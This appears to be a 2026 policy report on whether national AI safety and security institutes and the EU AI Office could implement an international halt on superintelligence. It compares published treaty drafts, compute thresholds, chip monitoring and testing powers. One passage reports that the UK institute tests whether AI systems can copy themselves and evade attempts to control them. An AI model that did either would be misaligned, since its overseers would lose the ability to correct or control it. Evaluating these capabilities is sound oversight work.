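# Using national AI safety and security institutes to carry out an international halt on superintelligence

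## National AI institutes, their international network and the idea of a halt treaty

Since 2023, nine countries and the European Union have set up or designated offices that test the most advanced AI systems and advise on their risks. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, which was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026. In the same period, researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties under which countries would stop developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially every mental task. Each country would need a body to apply such a treaty by finding out who owns the computing hardware, approving whatever stays legal, and admitting foreign inspectors. The institutes are the obvious candidates because few other civil servants know the technology well, but their suitability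 depends first on what governments built them to do.

### The institutes and their changing names

The UK moved first. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) traces the UK institute to a Foundation Model Taskforce that the government announced in April 2023. Ministers renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce that September. It later became the AI Safety Institute, which they announced in November, the month the UK hosted the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The US announced an institute the same month and placed it inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that works on measurement and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024.

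These three bodies all employed technical specialists, dealt only with the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. Araujo and colleagues regard the lack of powers as partly an advantage, because an office that issues no licences and punishes nobody can stay small, avoid procedure and keep out of political fights. The UK and US institutes did manage to hire some very well-known researchers. The EU's AI Office does many of the same things as an institute but also regulates the AI market under the EU's AI Act, which the UK and US bodies still have no authority to do in their own countries. Transformer's 2026 article *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says that neither federal agencies nor AI companies have any legal duty to listen to the US body.

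The institutes mostly run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluators decide what they want to find out, choose or build a set of tasks, try to get the best performance out of the model (called elicitation), score the results and check the logs for mistakes. In its early rounds, the UK institute tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert-level knowledge of chemistry and biology, and carry out long sequences of actions on their own. It also tested how easily users could bypass the models' safeguards.

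*CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that by May 2026 the US center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, and that developers frequently gave it versions with the safeguards weakened or removed. These versions are useful for testing because a model that refuses to discuss nerve agents may still contain a lot of information about them, and a tester who sees only the refusal learns little about that information.

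Evaluation is also an immature science, and more so now that many AI systems act as agents, working through many steps without a person prompting each one. In the Associated Press article *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent testing, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may record a success and miss a serious error the agent made along the way.

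Both governments renamed their institutes in 2025 but gave different reasons. On 14 February Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. The UK institute kept its basic job but covered a narrower range of subjects.

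The American change went further. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), dated 3 June, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*, Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. CAISI stayed inside NIST, which described it as industry's main US government contact for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025). Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the statement's plan for evaluations of "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Lutnick also asked the center to defend American companies abroad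 against regulation that Washington considers burdensome, which is an awkward task for a body that might one day enforce an international ban.

A third renaming, in the autumn of 2026, can mislead readers of US documents on this subject. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order, which the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints in full, telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The order uses the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, so the new official term covers ordinary AI, whether or not it surpasses human beings. (The president's science adviser had 60 days to propose a separate definition.) By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The mandate on NIST's *Center for Advancing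 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page is largely the 2025 one with the new term substituted: voluntary agreements with developers, unclassified evaluations of national security risks, assessments of foreign systems, and the same instruction to resist foreign regulation. In what follows, "superintelligence" always has the older meaning of AI that surpasses human beings.

The center's position in the government is also shifting. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials into the White House. A month later, the Associated Press reported that the center still had no permanent leader.

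### The Network

The institutes began to work together formally in 2024. At the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May, governments released a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science. On 21 November, representatives of ten institutes and offices met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. China is not a member. Araujo and colleagues, writing shortly before the launch, found a Chinese AI Safety Network, but it seemed to have little government involvement and had published little about its work.

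In its founding mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) called its members "technical organisations" and the Network itself a forum. The members listed four areas of joint work: researching the risks and capabilities of advanced AI and sharing the most relevant results, building common practices for testing, looking for shared ways to interpret test results, and bringing in countries at every level of development. The commitments are soft, since members "plan" and "intend" to do things, in line with their own mandates, and share results "as appropriate". No member promised to open a data centre to a foreign inspector or to act on another member's findings, and none of the four areas covers computing hardware.

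A year later, after a meeting in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, one of the main AI research conferences, the Network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It kept the same ten members, and the UK became its coordinator. The UK government's press release of 9 December 2025, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a refocusing on the science of measurement, so that testing can keep pace with the technology. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, justified the work mainly by saying that it would create trust and so allow AI to bring benefits. The Network, the UK institute and the US institute had now all dropped "safety" from their names, though other institutes, including Canada's and Singapore's, still use it.

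The Network's output since then has been about how to test well. In February 2026 the UK institute published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary of what members had settled in San Diego. They agreed that evaluators should state their objective before they start, report their methods openly enough for others to repeat the work, estimate their uncertainty, and take account of different languages and cultures. This advice is sensible but fairly basic, and the unsettled questions are more relevant to a treaty. Members and the companies they consulted had not agreed whether an evaluation should rest on a risk model, an account of how the measured ability could lead to harm, or how much evaluators should disclose when their methods might help somebody reproduce a dangerous capability. An inspectorate would need firm answers to both questions, because it would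 have to turn test results into decisions and share sensitive findings among states that do not trust one another.

Members planned to meet again at the India AI Impact Summit that month. In July 2026 they met in Seoul, alongside another large research conference, and completed their first joint guidance document. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as intended for third-party evaluators, who test models from outside the companies that build them. The guidance covers how to set objectives and choose benchmarks, make results from different evaluators comparable, improve elicitation step by step, and keep usable logs.

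Individual institutes addressed some of the open questions in their own papers. Canada's institute argued for maximum transparency about aims and methods, except for sensitive details such as datasets on weapons and cyber-attacks. France's institute advised evaluators with little time or money to first work out which decision their test will inform, who will make it, and which results would change that decision. The network's members will next work on best practice for AI agents.

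The Network is therefore a productive working group of testers with a record of agreeing on methods. It is not based on a treaty and has no authority to tell its members what to do.

### What a halt treaty would ban

A halt treaty is a proposed international agreement that would ban AI development leading towards superintelligence until it is judged safe. The idea comes from outside government. ControlAI, a campaign group in London, called for a 20-year prohibition in 2024. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California that has warned about superintelligence for more than two decades, published a detailed draft agreement in November 2025.

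A milder proposal is the conditional pause treaty, which Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten set out in a March 2025 paper. It would let development continue unless an evaluator found the risk unacceptable. A national institute would have quite different duties under the two treaties because it would have to measure different things.

A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model. Software feeds the model enormous amounts of data and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside it to improve its output. Developers do this on AI chips, which carry out many calculations at once. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication, and the standard measure of a training run's size is its total FLOP.

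The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 operations a second on paper, at the precision that developers commonly use, and perhaps 40 per cent of that during real training. At that rate a thousand H100s would reach the limit in about 29 days:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) = 2.5 million seconds

The draft's ceiling is low enough that it would stop work several companies already do routinely. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the size of training runs, estimates that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took around 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twenty times the ceiling.

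A limit on FLOP applies before there is a model to evaluate, either while the chips are running or before anyone has switched them on. To enforce it, officials have to know where the chips are, who controls them and what they are computing, and they can't learn this by testing a finished model's knowledge of chemistry. Evaluators would still matter under a halt treaty, especially when somebody has to judge whether development is safe enough to resume, but they would not do most of the daily work. A conditional pause treaty depends mainly on the evaluators' verdict, so it is much closer to what the institutes do now.

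No government has adopted a treaty of either kind. US Senator Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, have proposed a domestic ban on developing superintelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that the ban would carry penalties on a par with those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. In September 2026 President Trump instead asked the leading companies to police themselves under a voluntary pact. The Associated Press notes that his officials have not said how they will check that the companies comply.

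### Where the institutes might fit

Treaties that regulate a technology usually rely on two kinds of office, and civil aviation shows both. A British airline pilot holds a licence from the Civil Aviation Authority in the UK, which also oversees British airlines and can ground them. Behind many of its rules stands a treaty of 1944. The permanent staff of the International Civil Aviation Organization in Montreal look after that treaty: they help to prepare common standards, collect information from governments, and audit how well each country supervises its own airlines. The British regulator is a national implementing authority, the body a state names to apply a treaty at home, collect declarations and deal with the treaty organisation. The staff in Montreal are a technical secretariat. (The secretariat of a halt treaty would have a more intrusive job, because its own inspectors would visit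 sites as well as auditing the national regulators.)

If states signed a halt treaty, a government could name its institute as the national authority. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, would then receive declarations from data centre operators, approve or refuse training runs, accompany foreign inspectors and refer violations to prosecutors. It would keep its expertise and its contacts in the companies, but it would need legal powers it has never had, and it would become the regulator of firms that now give it access voluntarily.

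The secretariat could instead absorb the institutes. Few people can test a frontier model, and an international body starting from nothing would badly want to hire them. Absorption might mean that staff move over one by one, that the treaty adopts the Network's methods, or that whole functions move from national governments to the secretariat. Governments would have to accept losing experts they had hired largely to advise them.

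Finally, a government might bypass its institute and assign the treaty to an export control office, a nuclear regulator or an intelligence agency, because it sees counting chips and investigating secret projects as their kind of work. The institute would then keep writing test methods or decline. Countries could also choose differently. For example, the UK could put its institute in charge while the US runs the treaty from the White House, with the secretariat recruiting from both.

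## The tasks a halt treaty creates and who performs them in the published drafts

How much work a national institute could get depends on the treaty, and the published drafts leave very different amounts to national bodies. The most detailed draft is MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which has fifteen articles, commentary on most of them, and appendices on preparation and on finding chips. Scher and colleagues offer it as an illustration for negotiators to improve on and call many of its numbers guesses, but they specify who must act and by when for nearly every step.

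The MIRI draft divides the work among four actors. Each member state has duties inside its own borders. The Coalition Technical Body is the treaty's permanent staff, with divisions for tracking chips, checking how people use them, controlling research, handling intelligence and reviewing models. An Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, supervises the Technical Body. The two countries decide by consensus, pay the Technical Body's regular budget, and can each veto anything it does. American and Chinese inspectors, who act for their own governments rather than for the Technical Body, perform several of the most important tasks.

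### Training runs

Article IV obliges every state to ban training runs above the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP. States must also ban post-training (further training of a model that existed before the treaty) above 10^23 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate that developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the Strict Threshold by mid-2025. The files for many of these models are public and nobody can recall them, so the lower limit on post-training is meant to stop people from using them to build much stronger models.

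Training runs between the Monitored Threshold of 10^22 FLOP and the Strict Threshold stay legal if approved, and the state's role is mostly reporting. Before a run starts, the state sends the Technical Body the training code and a FLOP estimate, and gives the Technical Body's staff supervised access to the training data. American and Chinese inspectors then visit the site, check that the code uses only techniques on a list the Technical Body maintains, and approve the run in writing. Inspectors from either country can refuse approval. The Technical Body can also refuse if its staff cannot see enough of the data, and it can order a pause later if monitoring finds worrying abilities.

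A laboratory in Paris would therefore need American and Chinese signatures. The treaty would not require a French one, though France could impose its own licence as well. The American inspectors might come from the US institute, but the British, French and Japanese institutes would have no part in the decision. Nobody needs permission below the Monitored Threshold, but a thousand H100s reach it in under three hours, so requests would be frequent.

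The Technical Body proposes changes to the thresholds, and its director-general can impose an urgent change immediately for thirty days. The change then lapses unless both the United States and China agree to keep it.

### Chips

States have the most to do on hardware. Article V concerns covered chip clusters, which are sets of AI chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s. In 2025, 16 H100s cost about $500,000, so few private individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues chose the number by working out how long a cluster just under the limit would need to do something illegal. They assume lower-precision arithmetic, at which an H100 performs about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and they assume that training uses half of that. The time to reach the Monitored Threshold is then:

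10^22 ÷ (16 × 0.5 × 2 × 10^15) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

The Strict Threshold is a hundred times higher, and reaching it would take about two years. Someone with an undeclared cluster could therefore carry out a run that required approval without getting it, but a banned run would be very slow.

Within 120 days of the treaty's entry into force, each state must find all the covered clusters on its territory and bring them into facilities it has declared to the Technical Body. By the same deadline, it must submit a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and connections, with serial numbers where they exist, and then update it at least every 90 days. The owners keep their chips and can use them remotely. Before anyone moves chips, even within one country, the state must give 14 days' notice and the Technical Body must approve the transfer. A broken chip counts as a working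 one until the Technical Body certifies its destruction.

Large data centres are easy to find because they need power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Smaller clusters are harder to find, and the appendix on locating chips lists methods that domestic authorities can use. They can make owners report, check the sales records of chip and server companies, interview technicians, search premises, offer to buy chips, and run sting operations against smugglers. The appendix's expected timeline puts clusters above 10,000 H100s under monitoring on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters within two years. Article V allows 120 days for all of them, so a state could keep to this timeline and still breach the treaty.

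Once the chips are in declared facilities, member states monitor how they are used. The Technical Body coordinates this monitoring and chooses the methods under Article VII. These could include resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power use and network traffic, and reruns of declared computations to see whether the results match. If no available method gives enough assurance, the owner must switch the chips off, and inspectors verify that they stay off.

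Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories, so that inspectors can follow new chips from fabrication to installation. Members may normally sell chips to each other, but each sale of chip-making machines needs the consent of both the United States and China, because a country could join the treaty, build up its own chip production and then leave.

### Research and suspected violations

A limit on FLOP gets weaker as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would take 10^22 in a little over four years (3^4.2 is about 100), and a developer could then train it without telling anyone. Scher and colleagues therefore restrict research too, with some reluctance.

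Article VIII covers better ways of training general-purpose AI, methods for spreading a training run across many small sites, and advances in the design and manufacture of AI chips. The Technical Body's Research Controls division decides which of this work is "controlled" and which is "prohibited". Each state monitors controlled research, stops prohibited research, and sends a representative to the division.

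Only Article IX of the draft requires a specific national office. Each state "creates or empowers a domestic agency" to keep in touch with researchers who work close to the forbidden areas, penalise those who enter them, and run a secure channel for people who accidentally discover something restricted. The numbers are manageable if the agency concentrates on the most capable people. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000 and attendance at the top conferences at about 70,000.

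The agency shares this work with American and Chinese officials, who may interview researchers in any member country. The home state may supervise the interviews for misconduct. The officials may also place auditors inside organisations that look risky, such as former AI laboratories.

A state that suspects a violation can ask for a short-notice inspection, called a challenge inspection. The Executive Council must approve it by consensus, and the host country then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in. The host also has a say in who the inspectors are, and no country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year. Under the consensus rule, either the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Scher and colleagues rely on spying to fill some of this gap. Each government would use satellites and other intelligence methods, and the Technical Body would pass everything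 it learns to Washington and Beijing unfiltered. States would also have to set up channels for whistleblowers, protect them from retaliation and offer asylum to those from abroad.

Article XII leaves the final step, coercion, to states. A government with credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence may sabotage or destroy the hardware, by military means if necessary. The Executive Council reviews the action afterwards.

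### Model tests and the missing institutes

The draft covers model testing, which is most of what the institutes do now, in three short paragraphs near the end. Under Article XIII, the Technical Body may require tests of models that developers have trained within the limits. Its own officials run the tests, either in its facilities or in monitored data centres. National officials may learn which tests took place and receive a summary of the results, but they cannot access a model from another country unless the model's owner agrees.

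Officials would use these tests to check whether the compute thresholds are still low enough. If a model trained with 10^23 FLOP can do what used to take 10^24, the thresholds are too high, and somebody may have been doing forbidden research. Officials would also look for dangerous abilities in particular fields and for unexpected behaviour.

Scher and colleagues do not name any existing AI institute or give one a role. They come closest with the word "empowers" in Article IX, since a government could give the research agency's powers to its institute instead of founding a new body. An institute could also supply the representative to the Research Controls division. But as American precedents for the research agency, they cite the Department of Energy and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after US nuclear weapons. This suggests they had in mind an organisation accustomed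 to secrecy and to controlling what scientists may publish.

Article IV allows the Technical Body to grant exemptions from the training limits for activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles. An institute that wanted to retrain a large model to test it might therefore have to apply for an exemption, as a hospital or car company would.

The institutes' current work fits better in the preparatory phase. In an appendix on what governments could do today, Scher and colleagues recommend that the United States set up a team to assess models under a standard framework, and that an executive agency study what advanced AI means for cyber-attacks and for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. The US center was already doing roughly this work when they wrote the appendix. They also suggest that the United States and China agree on standards for evaluating biological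 and similar risks. An institute could therefore be important in preparing for the treaty but have little part in carrying it out, unless its government gave it new duties.

### Why a conditional pause needs evaluators

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews earlier proposals and recommends a treaty that gives the institutes a central role. They would set a compute threshold, decide how to calculate it and revise it over time. The paper does not suggest a number. When a developer exceeds the threshold, institutes or other public bodies would test the model at intervals during its development, with access to its internal workings as well as its answers. They could also demand a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risks stay below a set level.

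Other organisations do the rest. Accredited private auditors check the developer's information security and risk management. Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computing power those customers use to "a designated authority", which could be an institute but need not be. If the institutes find that a model poses an unacceptable risk, the state makes the developer stop.

DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The MIRI draft would make a new run of that size illegal, whether or not the model could help somebody make a virus. An inspector could establish the run's size from the number of chips, their speed and the hours they ran. Under a conditional pause, the FLOP count would at most trigger testing by the institute. The model's legality would depend on its abilities, so an institute that misjudged them would also misjudge whether the treaty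 permits it.

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly. They limit computation instead because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before it is trained, and they want to stop before a dangerous one exists. After that point, governments would have to control how people use the model as well as how they train new ones, which is more intrusive and harder to verify. However, a flat ban also prevents many harmless and useful models. A conditional pause avoids much of this loss if testers can recognise danger in time, but that is very uncertain, and Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge how immature evaluation is.

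They are less clear about what happens when a test is inconclusive, which would probably be common. In one sentence of their recommendations, institutes "should be convinced" that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. In the next, states pause development if the institutes determine that it poses one. If an institute can't tell either way, development would have to stop under the first wording and be allowed to continue under the second.

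The choice of default matters because the experts whom Scholefield and colleagues review disagree about who should have to prove what. Luca Righetti, a researcher on AI risk, assumes that governments will need proof of danger. He argues that a model that cannot answer hard biology questions is probably safe in that respect, but one that can answer them may still be unable to help a novice make a weapon. He therefore wants tests that would persuade politicians and the public, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts with access to the model could make a bioweapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil want developers to prove safety instead, as companies do in other dangerous industries, though they accept that nobody can yet explain how a model reaches its conclusions. Their rule would give an institute far more power, because doubt alone could stop a project.

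A conditional pause also needs a rule for whose verdict counts. Each institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so the others would have to recognise its results. The American institute would then judge American companies on behalf of all the others. In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues give a network of institutes the authority to pause development, but their detailed provisions leave enforcement to each state and include no procedure for resolving disagreements between institutes. They regard Chinese membership as essential, although China had no official national institute when they wrote. Other researchers had identified five Chinese organisations that together did similar work.

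Evaluation could become more important under a flat ban too. The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, partly because in August 2025 these models did not obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence by doing research themselves. That judgement is now more than a year old, and somebody would have to test it again before a treaty came into force. If it no longer held, inspectors would have to monitor what existing models are working on as well as whether anyone is training new ones.

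Somebody would also have to decide when the halt can end. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions such as a record of several years of solving problems in alignment, which is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. They do not say who would assess that record. In practice the decision would fall to the Executive Council, which can amend the treaty by consensus, and the Council would need very good technical advice.

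### Other drafts

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Much of its wording is identical to the MIRI draft's, including the training limits, the deadlines for the chip register and the national agency for research. But it distributes power quite differently, giving an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA) most of the tasks that the MIRI draft leaves to American and Chinese officials. The agency's staff review training runs, interview researchers and work as auditors inside risky organisations. A proposed run can go ahead if the agency does not respond within 30 days, though the agency can extend this deadline.

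Every member has a vote in the ISIA's conference, which elects ten of the fifteen seats on its Executive Council. The permanent members of the UN Security Council hold the other five. A majority of the Executive Council can order a challenge inspection, so neither the United States nor China could block one alone. The agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. Members may contribute voluntarily to safety research, test facilities and the exchange of good practice, and the Network already does some of this work. Countries with little computing power would probably prefer this version, but the United States and China might not, and no halt can work without them.

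An older and much shorter text, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), leaves nearly every task to states. It proposes a ban above 10^24 FLOP and national regulation above 10^21. The ban also covers possessing and using models above the limit, so it would reach many systems already in service, which the MIRI draft would leave alone. States report their own large concentrations of chips and investigate suspicious projects. They must also prepare and rehearse emergency plans for stopping a training run or withdrawing a dangerous model from users.

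Members promise only to negotiate in good faith to create an international agency, so the agency would come later. It would verify compliance, adjust the limits and study how to control powerful AI. Members could lift the ban if the agency found compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely. Until the agency exists, a national body would have much to do and little outside supervision. Regulators could require independent audits of models between the two limits, which would give an institute some testing work.

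*A Narrow Path*, which Miotti wrote with three co-authors in 2024, also favours measuring training computation. Scholefield and colleagues report that it considers computation easier for officials to monitor than the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. Tolga Bilge, one of the co-authors, had earlier drafted a treaty that added the task of developing models above 10^23 FLOP, which it gave to a joint international laboratory. Nobody, including the laboratory, could go beyond 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Scholefield and colleagues reject any such exemption for an international laboratory.

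As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, the 2023 proposal by Robert Trager and colleagues is a licensing system rather than a halt. An International AI Organisation would set standards and certify whole countries as complying with them. Companies would need a licence to train models above a compute threshold, and cloud providers could refuse anyone without one. Trager and colleagues suggest a threshold of 10^24 FLOP. To keep its certificate, a country would also have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified countries.

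This resembles the arrangement in civil aviation. It would give a national authority a larger role than the other proposals would, because the international body would judge a country largely by how well its own regulation works. It also requires a lot of trust in that regulation, since a government could run a convincing licensing office for private companies and a secret project elsewhere. The foreign inspectors in the MIRI draft are meant to address this possibility.

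### The tasks compared

The table shows who performs each of the main tasks in the four drafts that divide them up in most detail. "State" means that the treaty lets each government choose the responsible office.

| Task | Scher and colleagues | If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | Miotti | Scholefield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revise the compute limits | Technical Body, subject to US and Chinese vetoes | ISIA staff, with a Council majority | Yearly conference of states, later an agency | Institutes |
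| Stop illegal or unsafe runs | State | State | State | State, on the institutes' verdict |
| Approve permitted runs | US and Chinese inspectors | ISIA | State | Institutes |
| Find and register chips | State | State | State | Designated authority, using cloud companies' reports |
| Monitor the use of chips | States, with the Technical Body coordinating | ISIA | Left to negotiation | States, possibly with international inspectors |
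| Define forbidden research | Technical Body | ISIA | No such task | No such task |
| Check on researchers | National agency, with US and Chinese interviewers and auditors | National agency, with ISIA interviewers and auditors | No such task | No such task |
| Test models | Technical Body | ISIA, which can monitor runs and demand copies of models | Independent auditors, if the state requires them | Institutes or other public bodies |
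| Order challenge inspections | US and China jointly | Majority of the ISIA's Council | Left to negotiation | Possibly an international institution |

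## What the institutes can and cannot do today

To do its share of the work under a halt treaty, a national authority would need to be able to demand information, examine models before their release, and enter buildings. It would also need to know where the chips are and what they are computing, employ enough people, and have staff whom governments trust with secrets. The UK and US institutes have good access to unreleased models, but only because the companies agree to it. The EU AI Office can demand information and the European Commission can fine companies that refuse, but in the spring of 2026 officials in Brussels still had trouble getting access to the newest models. The two institutes and the AI Office know much more about models than about chips.

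### Testing by agreement

The US center tests models under agreements it negotiates separately with each developer. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026. The center had made similar agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Under these agreements, the center can test models from five leading developers before public release and assess them again afterward.

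In the same announcement, NIST reported the count of more than 40 evaluations but did not name the models or give any results. The number shows that companies regularly give the center access, but not how thorough the tests were or whether any developer changed its plans because of one.

Under these agreements the developer decides what to do about a bad result, and NIST mentions only "voluntary product improvements". The terms can also change when the government does, as they did for Anthropic and OpenAI. This works well enough for research, but it would not work for an office that forbids training runs, because the developer with the most to hide could stop cooperating.

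The center is better prepared to work with classified information. Its agreements allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from other parts of the government can take part. It also convenes the TRAINS Taskforce, which brings together experts on AI and national security from several agencies. When the government set up the taskforce in November 2024, its members included the Departments of Defense and Energy and the National Security Agency. Some tests need such experts. For example, anyone judging whether a model's advice on making a nerve agent would work has to know the right answer, which may be classified.

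The UK's AI Security Institute also works by agreement with companies. It describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and attributes its access to unreleased models to close collaboration with the companies. In June 2026 it had £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its August job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, calls it the world's largest and best-funded team working on advanced AI risks, which, if right, means the field is very small.

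HM Treasury promised the institute an additional £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), published on 24 October, but did not specify over how many years. The money would raise the annual budget by about 60 per cent if spread over three years, and by less than a fifth if spread over ten.

The UK institute has good access to models, even though it has no legal power to require it. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, a model that caused wide concern about cyber-attacks in 2026, to selected technology partners and security companies. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported in May that the UK institute was the only European authority to have tested the model directly. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* reported in October 2026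 that the institute's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, following work with developers and the US government.

The institute's tests go beyond weapons and cyber-attacks. It studies how reliably AI systems behave as their developers intend, and whether people could keep control of a system that does not. It also measures how well systems can do AI research on their own, copy themselves and evade attempts to control them. Because it tests systems' ability to do AI research, the institute is an obvious candidate to recheck the MIRI draft's judgement that people can keep using existing models.

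The UK institute's closeness to the AI companies would be harder to defend if it became their regulator. Its leaders include former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is how it gained so much of its knowledge. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announces £5.6 million from OpenAI and further support from Microsoft for the institute's Alignment Project. That is a reasonable way to fund research, but an institute that accepts money from OpenAI should not also decide whether OpenAI may train a model.

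### The EU AI Office's legal powers

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, is the exception. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for companies that provide general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers that the Office can use in sequence.

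The EU AI Office starts by asking the developer for documents, such as technical descriptions of a model and summaries of its training data, under Article 91 of the EU AI Act. If the answers are insufficient, or if the EU's panel of scientific experts raises an alert, Article 92 lets the Office evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must give the evaluators access to the model, which can include its source code. Under Article 93, the Office can then require the developer to reduce a risk, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Developers can instead offer commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding.

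The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, Google's parent, Christoph puts the maximum above €9 billion. He gives a lower ceiling of 1 per cent for companies that refuse to supply information or access. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 3 per cent for those offences too, which matches Article 101 as the EU adopted it in 2024. The difference matters because a company with a serious violation to hide may choose to withhold information if the fine for doing so is lower.

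A regulation in force since 10 August also sets the procedure for evaluations. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* summarises its rules on how developers must give access to their models, how the Commission selects experts, and how it protects confidential information. The law firm CMS noted that the draft would have let the Commission ask for a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) and for access to the infrastructure that hosts the model. That would be far more than the US center can demand from anybody.

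The Office used the first of its powers almost immediately. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests to 24 August (Mondaq says the 29th). One set asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluations, and how they monitor their models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the Office. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Chinese companies also received requests, and the Commission was still reviewing replies in October.

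The requests were probably binding in practice, although they were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq describes the requests to model developers as legally binding, and under Article 101 the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one. The title suggests otherwise because, for some AI products, EU law lets a company decline a simple request but not a formal decision.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) relays a report that by November the Commission had put further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, how they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, several campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to follow up the information requests with evaluations,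 fines and market withdrawals where necessary.

These powers should also improve the Office's access to models, which had been poor. In May, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, but The Decoder reported that four or five meetings with Anthropic about Claude Mythos Preview had not led to a similar offer. A Commission spokesperson would not say whether the Commission had asked for access. Since August the Office has been able to insist on access, if it is willing to face a dispute with the company.

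### What the European powers do not reach

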